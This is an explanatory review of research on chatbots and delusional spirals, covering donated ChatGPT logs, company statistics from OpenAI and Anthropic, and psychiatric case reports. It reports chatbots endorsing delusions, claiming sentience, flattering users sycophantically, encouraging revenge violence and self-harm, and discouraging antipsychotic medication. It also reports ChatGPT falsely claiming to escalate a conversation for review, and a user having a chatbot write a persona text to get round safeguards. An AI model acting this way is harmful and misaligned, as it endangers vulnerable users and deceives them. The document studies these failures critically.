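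In 116 cases Gemini applied a label that the human majority rejected, and in eight it missed a label that they accepted. Half of the 560 messages were ones Gemini had already flagged, which gave it more chances to apply a label wrongly. But in the other half, which the team picked at random, Gemini applied the label to 49 messages and the human majority to 25. The study's percentages may therefore be too high overall, though some labels are much more reliable than others. The human majority confirmed 13 of the 14 messages that Gemini had labelled as a chatbot claiming sentience, but only four of the 13 it had labelled as a chatbot attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas.

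### What the chatbots wrote

On average, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots endorsed or expressed delusions in 29.4% of their messages and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Such claims appeared in 18 of the 19 logs.

Moore and colleagues put sycophancy at more than 80% of chatbot messages in their introduction, but at more than 70% beside the chart of results. Both figures include things that good therapists also do and that are not failures in themselves. The most common kind of sycophancy they counted was praise or encouragement, in 65% of chatbot messages, and another was restating what the user had said, in 36.3%. One chatbot told someone with grandiose beliefs that their idea could become "multibillion-dollar IP", which is harder to defend. Gemini found such claims of grand significance in 37.5% of chatbot messages, but the human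 check suggests the true figure is much lower.

The team's summaries of individual logs show how these behaviours combined. One user doubted the chatbot's claims about AI sentience and brought it articles and the opinions of people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something others wanted to suppress. Another user came to believe they could see into the future after the chatbot gave them a mistaken explanation of some physics. They decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it.

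Some passages in the logs closely resemble what researchers had seen in tests. In the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o called itself "an emergent mind" after receiving the conversation of the invented patient Lee. In one of the donated logs, a chatbot told a real user, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence."

The test ended with the model's reply, whereas the logs also record what users did afterwards. Several users invented rituals and coded messages to bring "their" chatbot back in each new conversation. One had the chatbot write a text to preserve its personality despite the product's safeguards, then pasted that text into conversation after conversation, revising it along the way. Another began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

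Most tests would miss this because they start with an empty chat and stop early. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) unusually tested chat apps as well as the models behind them, but each of its 56 conversations lasted only 20 turns. Short conversations are realistic, since most of those in the logs were short too, but a user who pastes in last month's persona is in effect continuing an earlier conversation.

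### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Because errors matter more for suicidal and violent messages, two team members read every user message that Gemini had given either label. They confirmed the label for 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. The team then looked at the three messages that followed each confirmed message.

After a suicidal message, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain 66.2% of the time. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time, or after about seven messages. Its replies to violent messages were worse. It discouraged violence after only 16.7% of them and encouraged or facilitated it after 33.3%, or about 27 messages. (One sentence in the paper puts that last figure at 17%, but the chart shows 33.3%.)

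These rates are uncertain, partly because a few conversations could account for much of the result. Only three participants sent five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more of the violent ones. The two reviewers also checked only the users' messages, not Gemini's labels on the replies. In the earlier check, the human majority confirmed only three of the ten messages that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence, and three of the ten it had labelled as facilitating self-harm. Gemini may label replies more accurately when the user has just mentioned violence, but the study didn't test that.

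At least one of the violent exchanges shows a clear failure in real use, even if the 33.3% figure is wrong. A user wrote that he would find a way to kill people at an AI company, which he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

### Affection and longer conversations

Fifteen of the 19 users sent at least five messages expressing romantic interest in the chatbot, and all of them expressed friendship or partnership with it. To see whether such messages went with longer conversations, the team counted how many messages followed each one, then compared messages labelled with a given theme to those without it at the same relative point in a conversation. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, and over 50%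 longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

One explanation is that affection from the chatbot keeps people talking. Another is that people who are already absorbed both talk for longer and draw more affection out of the chatbot. A third is that longer conversations themselves make the chatbot more affectionate. An experiment in *DelusionEval* supports the third explanation. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 an extra 100 messages of earlier conversation, its rate of relationship-affirming replies rose by about six percentage points. This does not rule out the other two explanations.

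Differences between users also complicate this. Romantic messages made up 9.1% of the chatbot's output for the average participant but about a fifth of all chatbot messages in the logs, so the heaviest users must have received far more of them. If people who want a romantic partner simply have longer conversations than people who want help with physics, the same pattern would appear without any individual message keeping anyone talking. The team accounted for repeated messages from the same person when calculating margins of error, but did not compare each person only with themselves.

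In the policy brief *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, Agnew, Moore and colleagues write that chatbots' "conversation tactics may be leading to excessive use." This claim is tentative. An experiment could test it by randomly giving some users a less affectionate chatbot and comparing how long each group talked.

The study also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to claim sentience within three messages. This is partly because the study counts any claim to have emotions, including "I love you", as a claim of sentience, so one affectionate reply can count as both romance and a claim of sentience.

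### Whether the user or the chatbot drives the escalation

A chatbot that repeats a user's delusions may be worsening those delusions or only echoing them. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two using almost the same set of logs, also from 19 people. They labeled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, then built a statistical model to predict each label from the messages before it.

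In the model, each delusional message makes further delusional messages more likely, and this effect fades as the conversation continues. The model includes four such effects, because the user and the chatbot can each influence the other's later messages and their own. For each, the researchers estimated how strong the effect is at first and how quickly it halves. If another delusional message arrives before the last one's effect has faded, the two effects add up.

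| Who influences whom | Initial strength (log-odds) | Messages until the push halves | Average push over the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which lets effects from different sources be added together. An increase of 1.09 in the log-odds roughly triples the odds that a message is delusional, and an increase of 0.38 raises them by a little under half. The halving times count only messages from whoever is being influenced.

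A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect is almost gone a few replies later. The chatbot's messages affect the user less at first, but for longer. They have by far their largest effect on the chatbot's own later messages. Once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, it tends to keep doing so, and each new endorsement comes before the effect of the last has faded. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users tend to set off sharp rises in delusional content, which the chatbot then sustains.

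If that is right, reducing sycophancy would not be enough, because a chatbot that agreed with the user less readily could still stick to what it had written an hour earlier. Developers would also need to test whether a model can recover from its own bad reply, as Claude Opus 4.5 often did in the Lee experiment.

The model that allowed the chatbot to influence the user fitted the logs significantly better than one without that influence. But with nearly 400,000 messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant. The method also shows only that the chatbot's replies help predict the user's later messages, which does not establish that they cause them. A user who has stopped sleeping may grow more deluded whatever the chatbot writes, and if the chatbot's replies change first, the user's decline will appear in the model as the chatbot's influence.

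The labelling may also have made the influences seem stronger than they are. The labelling model read the three preceding messages as context for each judgment, so one delusional message could have made the next look delusional too. However, this cannot easily explain why some influences last so much longer than others.

The tests with altered histories offer better evidence that earlier conversation affects the chatbot, because researchers controlled what the model received. But they cannot show how the chatbot affects the user, which matters most for harm. Mehta and colleagues say it would be unethical to test this directly by trying to make people delusional. A safer experiment could test whether a chatbot that does more to correct delusional beliefs helps people who already hold them.

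### What happened outside the chats

People can write things in a chat log that never happened. However, Moore and colleagues report that some participants were referred by journalists, who had investigated and confirmed events described in those participants' logs. The paper does not match the confirmed events to individual logs. It reports that one participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, and that others spent weeks deluded, which badly damaged their relationships and careers.

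For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had experienced one. According to Moore and colleagues, many participants in their own study also gave interviews for this project, and their accounts matched their chat logs. Interviewees often began with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role play or grand theories developed with the chatbot. Some contacted outsiders about their discoveries or pursued patents. Interviewees also described losing sleep and money, and strained relationships.

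An interview is weaker confirmation than a reporter's investigation, because the person interviewed also supplied the chat log. Neither shows why the events happened. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) overstates the evidence when it says the spirals "led to ruined relationships and careers". The researchers had no diagnoses or medical records, so they could not tell whether a participant was already becoming ill before the chats turned delusional. For these participants, the evidence reaches the fourth level, harm after use.

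### What donated logs can and cannot establish

Chat logs preserve the exact words of a conversation, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of ChatGPT conversations shared by a user, Allan Brooks. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. When he realised what had happened and wanted OpenAI to know, ChatGPT told him it was escalating the conversation for review inside the company, which it had no ability to do. If Brooks had only described this later, a sceptic could have suggested that he misunderstood.

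Donated logs are also fuller than the excerpts lawyers quote in court, but they aren't complete. Some participants supplied only one conversation. ChatGPT's export files also keep alternative versions of a chat when a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, and the team analysed only one version of each chat. If users kept asking until they got an answer they liked, the analysis would miss some of the replies that challenged them.

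Outsiders can check only part of the work. Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026) gives approved researchers access to anonymized excerpts, but forbids them from linking these to other data in ways that could identify anyone. This protects the participants, but it also prevents researchers from using the excerpts to look up someone's medical history. Linking chats to health records will require a new study with new consent.

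A more basic problem is that there is no comparison group. The chatbots praised or encouraged these users in 65% of the chatbots' messages, but perhaps ChatGPT did the same for everyone in 2025. If so, praise alone cannot explain why these 19 people ran into trouble. To find out what was different, researchers would need logs from people who used the same models just as heavily and stayed well, but such people have little reason to answer an advertisement about chatbot harm.

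The logs come from older models, so they are limited evidence about current products. In the excerpts chosen for *DelusionEval* because a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, 85.4% of the original replies endorsed one. When Moore and colleagues replayed those excerpts to GPT-5.4, 1.2% of its replies did. The choice of excerpts probably exaggerates the drop, but the drop is too large to dismiss. A donor's log might look very different if they had used GPT-5.4, but perhaps not if they had used Grok 4.20.

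Even with these limits, the logs establish that released chatbots endorsed real users' delusions, repeatedly and sometimes for months. Clinical guidance advises against colluding with delusions, so this is a failure in live use. The logs don't show how often it happens, because the study would look the same whether these 19 people were nearly everyone affected or 19 of 200,000 affected. The percentages describe messages within logs that the team chose for their delusions, so they can't be generalized to all ChatGPT users. Estimating a rate would require a random sample of all conversations, which only the companies have.

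## What companies measure in live conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rates drawn from their own users' conversations. OpenAI's best-known figures are the share of users who show signs of distress, while Anthropic's most useful ones are the share of conversations in which the chatbot's replies could have made matters worse.

### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users had conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It put the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%, and the share with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted such shares into numbers of people. At 800 million weekly users, 0.15%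 is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. Some people belong to more than one group, so the three figures can't be added together.

These figures count people in distress, not chatbot failures. The 560,000 figure doesn't show how well ChatGPT answered those people or whether it made any of them ill. Press coverage sometimes misreported what OpenAI had measured. City AM's *ChatGPT* described explicit signs of possible planning or intent as "routine suicidal thoughts", which are different and probably much more common.

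It is also hard to estimate a yearly total from a weekly figure. The total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. OpenAI has the data to narrow that range.

By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The company gave no new estimates of distress with that number. If the October shares still held, 0.15% would now be at least 1.35 million people, but the shares may have changed along with the product and its users.

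### Why rare signs are hard to count

Nobody at OpenAI can read hundreds of millions of people's messages, so software has to look for the signs. In a footnote, OpenAI compared this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its specificity). The sensitivity and specificity are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates. Among a million users, 700 show signs and the detector flags 630 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300, or about 999 people. In total it flags 1,629 people, or 0.16% of users, which is more than twice the true rate. Only 39% of the flags are correct.

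The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on specificity, even among detectors that most people would call accurate. At 99.99% specificity, the detector would wrongly flag only 100 people, and 86% of its flags would be correct. At 99%, it would wrongly flag almost 10,000, and only 6% of its flags would be correct.

The same arithmetic can estimate the true rate from the flagged rate. If OpenAI's 0.07% were the share of users flagged by a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity, the true rate would be about 0.02%. A company can correct for the detector's errors by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations. OpenAI called its figures "our current best estimates" and warned that they could change materially, but did not explain what correction, if any, it had made.

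Detection errors also affect any estimate of how often the chatbot fails. Wrongly flagged conversations are mostly ordinary ones with acceptable replies, so including them makes the chatbot look safer. Conversations the detector misses probably contain subtler signs of illness. A chatbot trained on the same definitions may miss those signs too, and some of its worst replies would then go uncounted.

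### A large fall from an unknown starting rate

OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October 2025. It estimated that in live traffic the new version gave 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standard than the 15 August version did in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and related problems. The estimated reduction was also 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. The standard was a set of detailed guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies, describing good and bad replies to each kind of conversation. OpenAI has since replaced both versions several times.

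OpenAI did not publish the failure rate before the update, so outsiders cannot calculate how many failures there were. Suppose each of the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania received one reply that mattered. The 65% cut OpenAI reported could mean a drop from 56,000 failures a week to 19,600 if 10% of those replies had fallen short before, or from 5,600 to 1,960 if only 1% had.

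The severity of the failures is also unknown. A reply counted as a failure if it did "not fully comply" with the standard, which could cover anything from omitting a suggestion to see a doctor to endorsing a delusion. A 65% fall could therefore be mostly in minor failures, or it could include the worst ones.

Even so, the claimed 65% drop would leave about a third of the original rate. By the company's own standard, then, ChatGPT was failing some distressed users in live use both before and after the update.

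The new model's share of the improvement is less clear. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credited both the model and "additional safeguards." The company had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

### Hard tests and clinicians' ratings

News reports often cite the fall measured in live traffic alongside two other sets of results, which are based on different conversations and sometimes involve a different older model.

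| Area | Fall in failing replies, live traffic | Acceptable replies on hard tests, August to October version | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

OpenAI built the tests from difficult conversations chosen because they were likely to draw out bad replies, so the 27% does not mean that ChatGPT had been giving bad replies to 73% of people with signs of psychosis. OpenAI explained in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that its existing models were not yet handling these cases well, which means the older model was almost bound to score low. (A system card is the safety document a developer publishes with a model.) The addendum also states that the error rates "are not representative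 of average production traffic".

On that test, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a relative fall of 89%, compared with 65% in live traffic. The gap may exist because OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to train the model and to grade it, so the model may improve most on the kinds of cases its developers already know about. The test also contains a different mix of conversations, which alone could explain the gap.

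Results also vary with the test. In OpenAI's post, the August version scored 77% on suicide and self-harm. In the addendum, published the same day, it scored 87.4% on conversations about the intent to self-harm and 80.5% on requests for self-harm instructions.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to compare the new model with GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. These raw figures include agreement by chance. If each clinician had judged half the replies desirable, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, and 71% to 77% would correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54. That is moderate agreement, close to what the clinicians in Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulations achieved. A score of 92% therefore reflects one defensible view of good care, and another panel might have judged some replies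 differently.

### System cards since October 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) compares how often the new and old models gave undesired replies in A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users at the same time. This is more useful than OpenAI's earlier evidence because news events and seasonal changes affect both groups equally.

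Most of the differences were too uncertain to interpret. Both new models seemed slightly better on mental health than the ones they replaced. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, though better than the August one. The only result with high statistical confidence was an improvement in emotional reliance for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI published no absolute rates here either.

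The uncertainty comes from how rare the relevant conversations are. Suppose two models each go to a million users. If 700 users in each group show signs of psychosis or mania, and 5% of those receive a bad reply, that is 35 people per group. Chance alone could easily make it 30 in one group and 40 in the other, which would look like a rise of a third.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable replies on the hard self-harm test fell from 92.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 89.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI said it "did not observe an increase" in undesirable replies about self-harm in live experiments, and that it would look into why the two results disagreed. If those experiments were as imprecise as the ones for GPT-5.1, OpenAI could have missed a moderate increase. In May 2026, it again reported no increase for GPT-5.5 Instant, this time for mental health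 and emotional reliance as well as self-harm.

Results on the hard tests are difficult to track over time. The table shows the percentage of acceptable replies on the self-harm test as OpenAI reported it in March, in its May card for GPT-5.5 Instant, and in an August update.

| Model | March 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 87.4 | 83.6 | |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 92.3 | 93.6 | |
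| GPT-5.3 Instant | 89.5 | 88.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June version | | | 93.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 93.4 |

GPT-5.3 Instant's score fell by almost five points between March and August. OpenAI explained that figures from different cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and test conversations change, and because it scores the latest version of each older model. Comparisons within a single column are fairer. There, self-harm results worsened after GPT-5.2 Instant and recovered with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, so newer models were not always safer.

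For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI also introduced tests in which a simulated user reacts to the model over a long conversation. The model scored 98.5% on mental health, 99.2% on emotional reliance and 91.1% on self-harm. These are percentages of acceptable replies, not conversations, so a conversation with 49 acceptable replies and one dangerous one would score 98%, even though the dangerous reply might matter more to the user than the other 49.

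In May 2026 OpenAI described a safeguard for dangers that emerge slowly. A separate model writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe replies about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%" in long test conversations. With summaries from earlier chats, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI did not give the starting point, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions, which in the donated logs often built up over weeks of separate chats.

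In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation. The newer model improved on conversations where no single message reveals the risk of self-harm, and on tests of how it treats teenagers, including those with eating disorders. OpenAI again warned against using the results to estimate how often failures occur in typical use. None of these 2026 documents gives the share of distressed users who received a failing reply.

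### How people use Claude for support

Anthropic studies conversations with Claude using Clio, a tool in which language models label and summarize chats so that researchers can see patterns without reading individual chats. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations from adults with free and Pro accounts and found that 131,484 of them (2.9%) were affective, meaning that the person came for something like advice, counselling or company. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

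In less than 10% of the supportive conversations, Claude resisted something the user wanted or had written, typically for safety reasons, such as when the user asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. We can't treat this figure as a failure or success rate without knowing how many conversations called for resistance.

Anthropic also compared the emotional tone of users' first three messages with their last three and found that it usually became slightly more positive. The company called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring". However, users may also sound happier after a chatbot affirms a delusion, such as the belief that they are a prophet. Anthropic noted that people also tend to describe a problem first and discuss it more calmly later. The study deliberately left out the reinforcement of delusions and did not follow anyone over time, so it has little bearing on the most serious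 concerns.

### How often Claude distorted a user's view of reality

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took up the question the earlier study had left out. The team, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 60% of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have been released since. The researchers looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a conversation leading someone to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that do not reflect their own values.

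Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. A severe rating for reality distortion meant Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) received that rating. The Decoder reported severe rates on the other two scales of 1 in 2,100 for moral judgments handed over to Claude and 1 in 6,000 for personal decisions and actions.

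Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% is the closest thing to a published failure rate for live use, because it is the share of conversations in which Claude's own replies were the problem. OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07% is the share of users who showed signs of illness during a week, regardless of how ChatGPT replied.

The overall average includes many conversations in which the danger rarely arises. About 40% of the sample concerned software development, where less than 1% of conversations received a moderate or severe rating on any of the three scales. The share was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for health and wellness. The risk for someone using Claude for support is therefore higher than the overall average.

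The summaries of severe cases resemble the donated ChatGPT logs. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organized surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it agreed that users were prophets or gods. Claude rarely invented false claims outright. Most often it agreed with something the user already believed, and in most of the conversations the distortion grew as the user built on each confirmation.

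Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had accepted a false belief or acted on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and the summaries also include financial losses and damage to health. Most of these users still held the belief when the conversation ended. If the users' accounts are accurate, some of these cases reach the fourth level of evidence, harm after use. But the researchers saw only single conversations and did not check what had happened outside them or whether the person had been ill beforehand. The true rate is probably higher, because people who act on a false belief may never return to tell the chatbot.

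The classifier's accuracy is harder to judge. Its rating was within one level of a human's on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time, but that measure counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as agreement. Severe cases are so rare that a few such errors could change their measured rate considerably. The first screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The team advised against treating the results as precise.

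Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers looked for trends in more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate and severe ratings became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had been released shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and the people giving feedback may have changed. More vulnerable users, or more willingness to discuss personal problems, could have produced the same increase.

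Users rated the worrying conversations more favorably than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had sent a message written by Claude and regretted it. A company that relied on such ratings to find unsafe replies would miss many of them, and training a model to get high ratings could make the problem worse.

### Sycophancy in personal advice

A later study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), used a broader definition of failure and found a much higher rate. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of those, users asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these 38,000 conversations. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38%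 for those about spirituality.

These rates can't be compared with the much higher rate from the donated logs, because Moore and colleagues counted any praise or encouragement in those logs. Anthropic's grader checked for praise out of proportion to the idea, or a failure to speak frankly and hold a position under pressure.

Claude's rate of sycophancy was 18% when users pushed back against its first answer and 9% when they did not. A person with a firm false belief is likely to push back often. Anthropic used these patterns to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, then gave the new models real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The test was deliberately hard, so sycophancy may not fall by half in live use.

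Anthropic focused on relationships because that topic produced the most sycophantic conversations in total. This is a reasonable way to help the most people, but the most common failures may not be the most dangerous. Spirituality had the highest rate of sycophancy, and the severe cases in the December data included many grand spiritual claims.

### How far to rely on the companies

The main argument for using these figures is that only a company can draw a random sample of its users' conversations. In *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* (Spichak, 2026), the psychiatrist John Torous says that much of the best data comes from companies. "Yes, they could be lying," he adds, but readers "kind of have to take their word for it."

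Some of what the companies published was unflattering, so public relations alone is unlikely to explain all of it. Anthropic reported that worrying conversations had become more common in its feedback data and that users liked them. OpenAI reported lower self-harm scores for a model it was releasing that day. Outside review is rare, but *Who's in Charge?* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

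City AM objected that OpenAI had used its own definition of a desirable reply. This is a serious problem because OpenAI also chooses which results to release and can revise the definition between reports. Outside researchers can't test whether a stricter definition would change the results. Sharma and colleagues did publish their prompts and rating scales, so another company could repeat their analysis on its own conversations, as could an independent group if a company gave it access.

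The figures also cover only two companies, whose newest models endorsed delusions less often than Gemini or Grok in *DelusionEval*. Anthropic warned that products made for role play, companionship or therapy could show very different patterns. Claude's rate of 1 in 1,300 in December 2025 can't be assumed to hold for Character.AI, or even for ChatGPT.

None of this company data shows what happened to people afterwards, though the companies could collect that information. OpenAI already gives different models to different groups of users and compares the replies. If it also asked consenting users in each group about their sleep, their beliefs and any hospital care, it could begin to test whether safer replies lead to better health. Anthropic has proposed the smaller step of interviewing people some time after they have asked Claude for advice.

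## Psychiatric case reports and hospital records

Psychiatrists usually examine the patient and follow the illness, but they seldom see the patient's conversations with the chatbot. Companies that can count bad replies rarely learn what happened to the people who received them. Some psychiatrists publish case reports, which describe a single patient, and others search thousands of patients' notes for mentions of chatbots.

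### A woman who looked for her dead brother

One of the first case reports, *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), came from psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco. It describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy). She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant and a stimulant. She had worked with language models and understood how they function, but had never used a chatbot.

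The patient began using GPT-4o after what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. She asked it some ordinary questions, but she also asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had made an AI copy of himself for her to find. She spent another sleepless night giving the chatbot details about him and urging it to use "magical realism energy".

ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew convinced that she could talk to him, it assured her that she was not crazy but "at the edge of something".

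Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotic drugs. Her delusions went away completely on the third, cariprazine, with a sedative at night when she needed it. She left after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, though her doctors had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder.

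Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both earlier drugs. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and had it act as a therapist. Her account had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep because of air travel and again came to believe she was in touch with her brother. She also believed that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, restarted cariprazine and went home after three days.

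This case reaches the third and fourth levels of evidence, because the chat log contains the failure and the hospital documented the harm. It is less clear whether the chatbot contributed to the harm, because Ms. A had gone without sleep, was taking a stimulant, had lost her brother, and described a longstanding tendency towards "magical thinking". The idea that her brother had left something for her to find also seems to have been her own, since she brought it to the chatbot.

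Pierre and colleagues concluded from the logs that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming Ms. A's first delusions. The delusions in her second episode arose largely without its encouragement, and the team accepts that this supports the view that its role was coincidental. Both could be true if she was prone to psychosis and the chatbot hastened or worsened the first episode. Her recovery doesn't establish the chatbot's role, because the hospital changed her sleep and her medication at the same time.

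### Cases that took a different course

In some other cases, the clearest concern is that the chatbot interfered with treatment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours over six nights. He had also talked at length with GPT-4o, and later gave his doctors a transcript.

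The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan, but it mostly affirmed his belief that he was having a spiritual awakening. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, and then praised him for checking in. Doctors in the emergency department prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic. The chatbot discouraged him from taking it, and he refused, telling the doctors that the chatbot's advice had influenced him.

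Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness. His refusal is easier to connect to the chatbot, because his explanation matches the transcript. It is unclear how much the refusal harmed him. He accepted olanzapine once doctors detained him on a ward, but he later stopped taking it against medical advice and still recovered.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already had a diagnosis of psychosis when his chatbot use escalated. He spent most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. After six weeks his symptoms had barely improved. His doctors learned the likely reason only because a peer-support worker had gained his trust.

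Doctors switched the patient to long-acting injections so that he no longer had to decide each day whether to take his medication, and his delusions weakened over about three months. By then he was also using the chatbot less and attending a support group, so the injections may not fully explain the improvement. The report does not name the product or quote a chat log, which makes it weaker evidence of a chatbot failure than the two cases with transcripts.

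A long chat history can show that a patient was talking to a chatbot before the hospital visit, but not that the chatbot caused the illness. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot, which the report does not name, had falsely told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. By the time her parents took her to hospital, she had gone a week without sleep and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians.

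The patient probably also had a viral infection, had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, and had a family history of mood disorder. About two months later, she became depressed and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, which can cause a manic episode without any chatbot use. The conversations may still have contributed, for instance by keeping her awake. She recalled staying up for five hours a night to talk to her "replacement friend".

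AI can also be the subject of a delusion without a chatbot having endorsed anything. In *Machine Madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe a 41-year-old man who believed that unseen forces were targeting him because of his freelance work with AI. He used cannabis and anabolic steroids, and drugs had made him psychotic before. Caldwell and Ho suspect that AI made him worse because he worked ever longer hours with it and slept very little. Pierre and colleagues cite another case, in which a patient became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. The danger there was a toxic substance, and even a chatbot that never flattered anyone could have suggested it.

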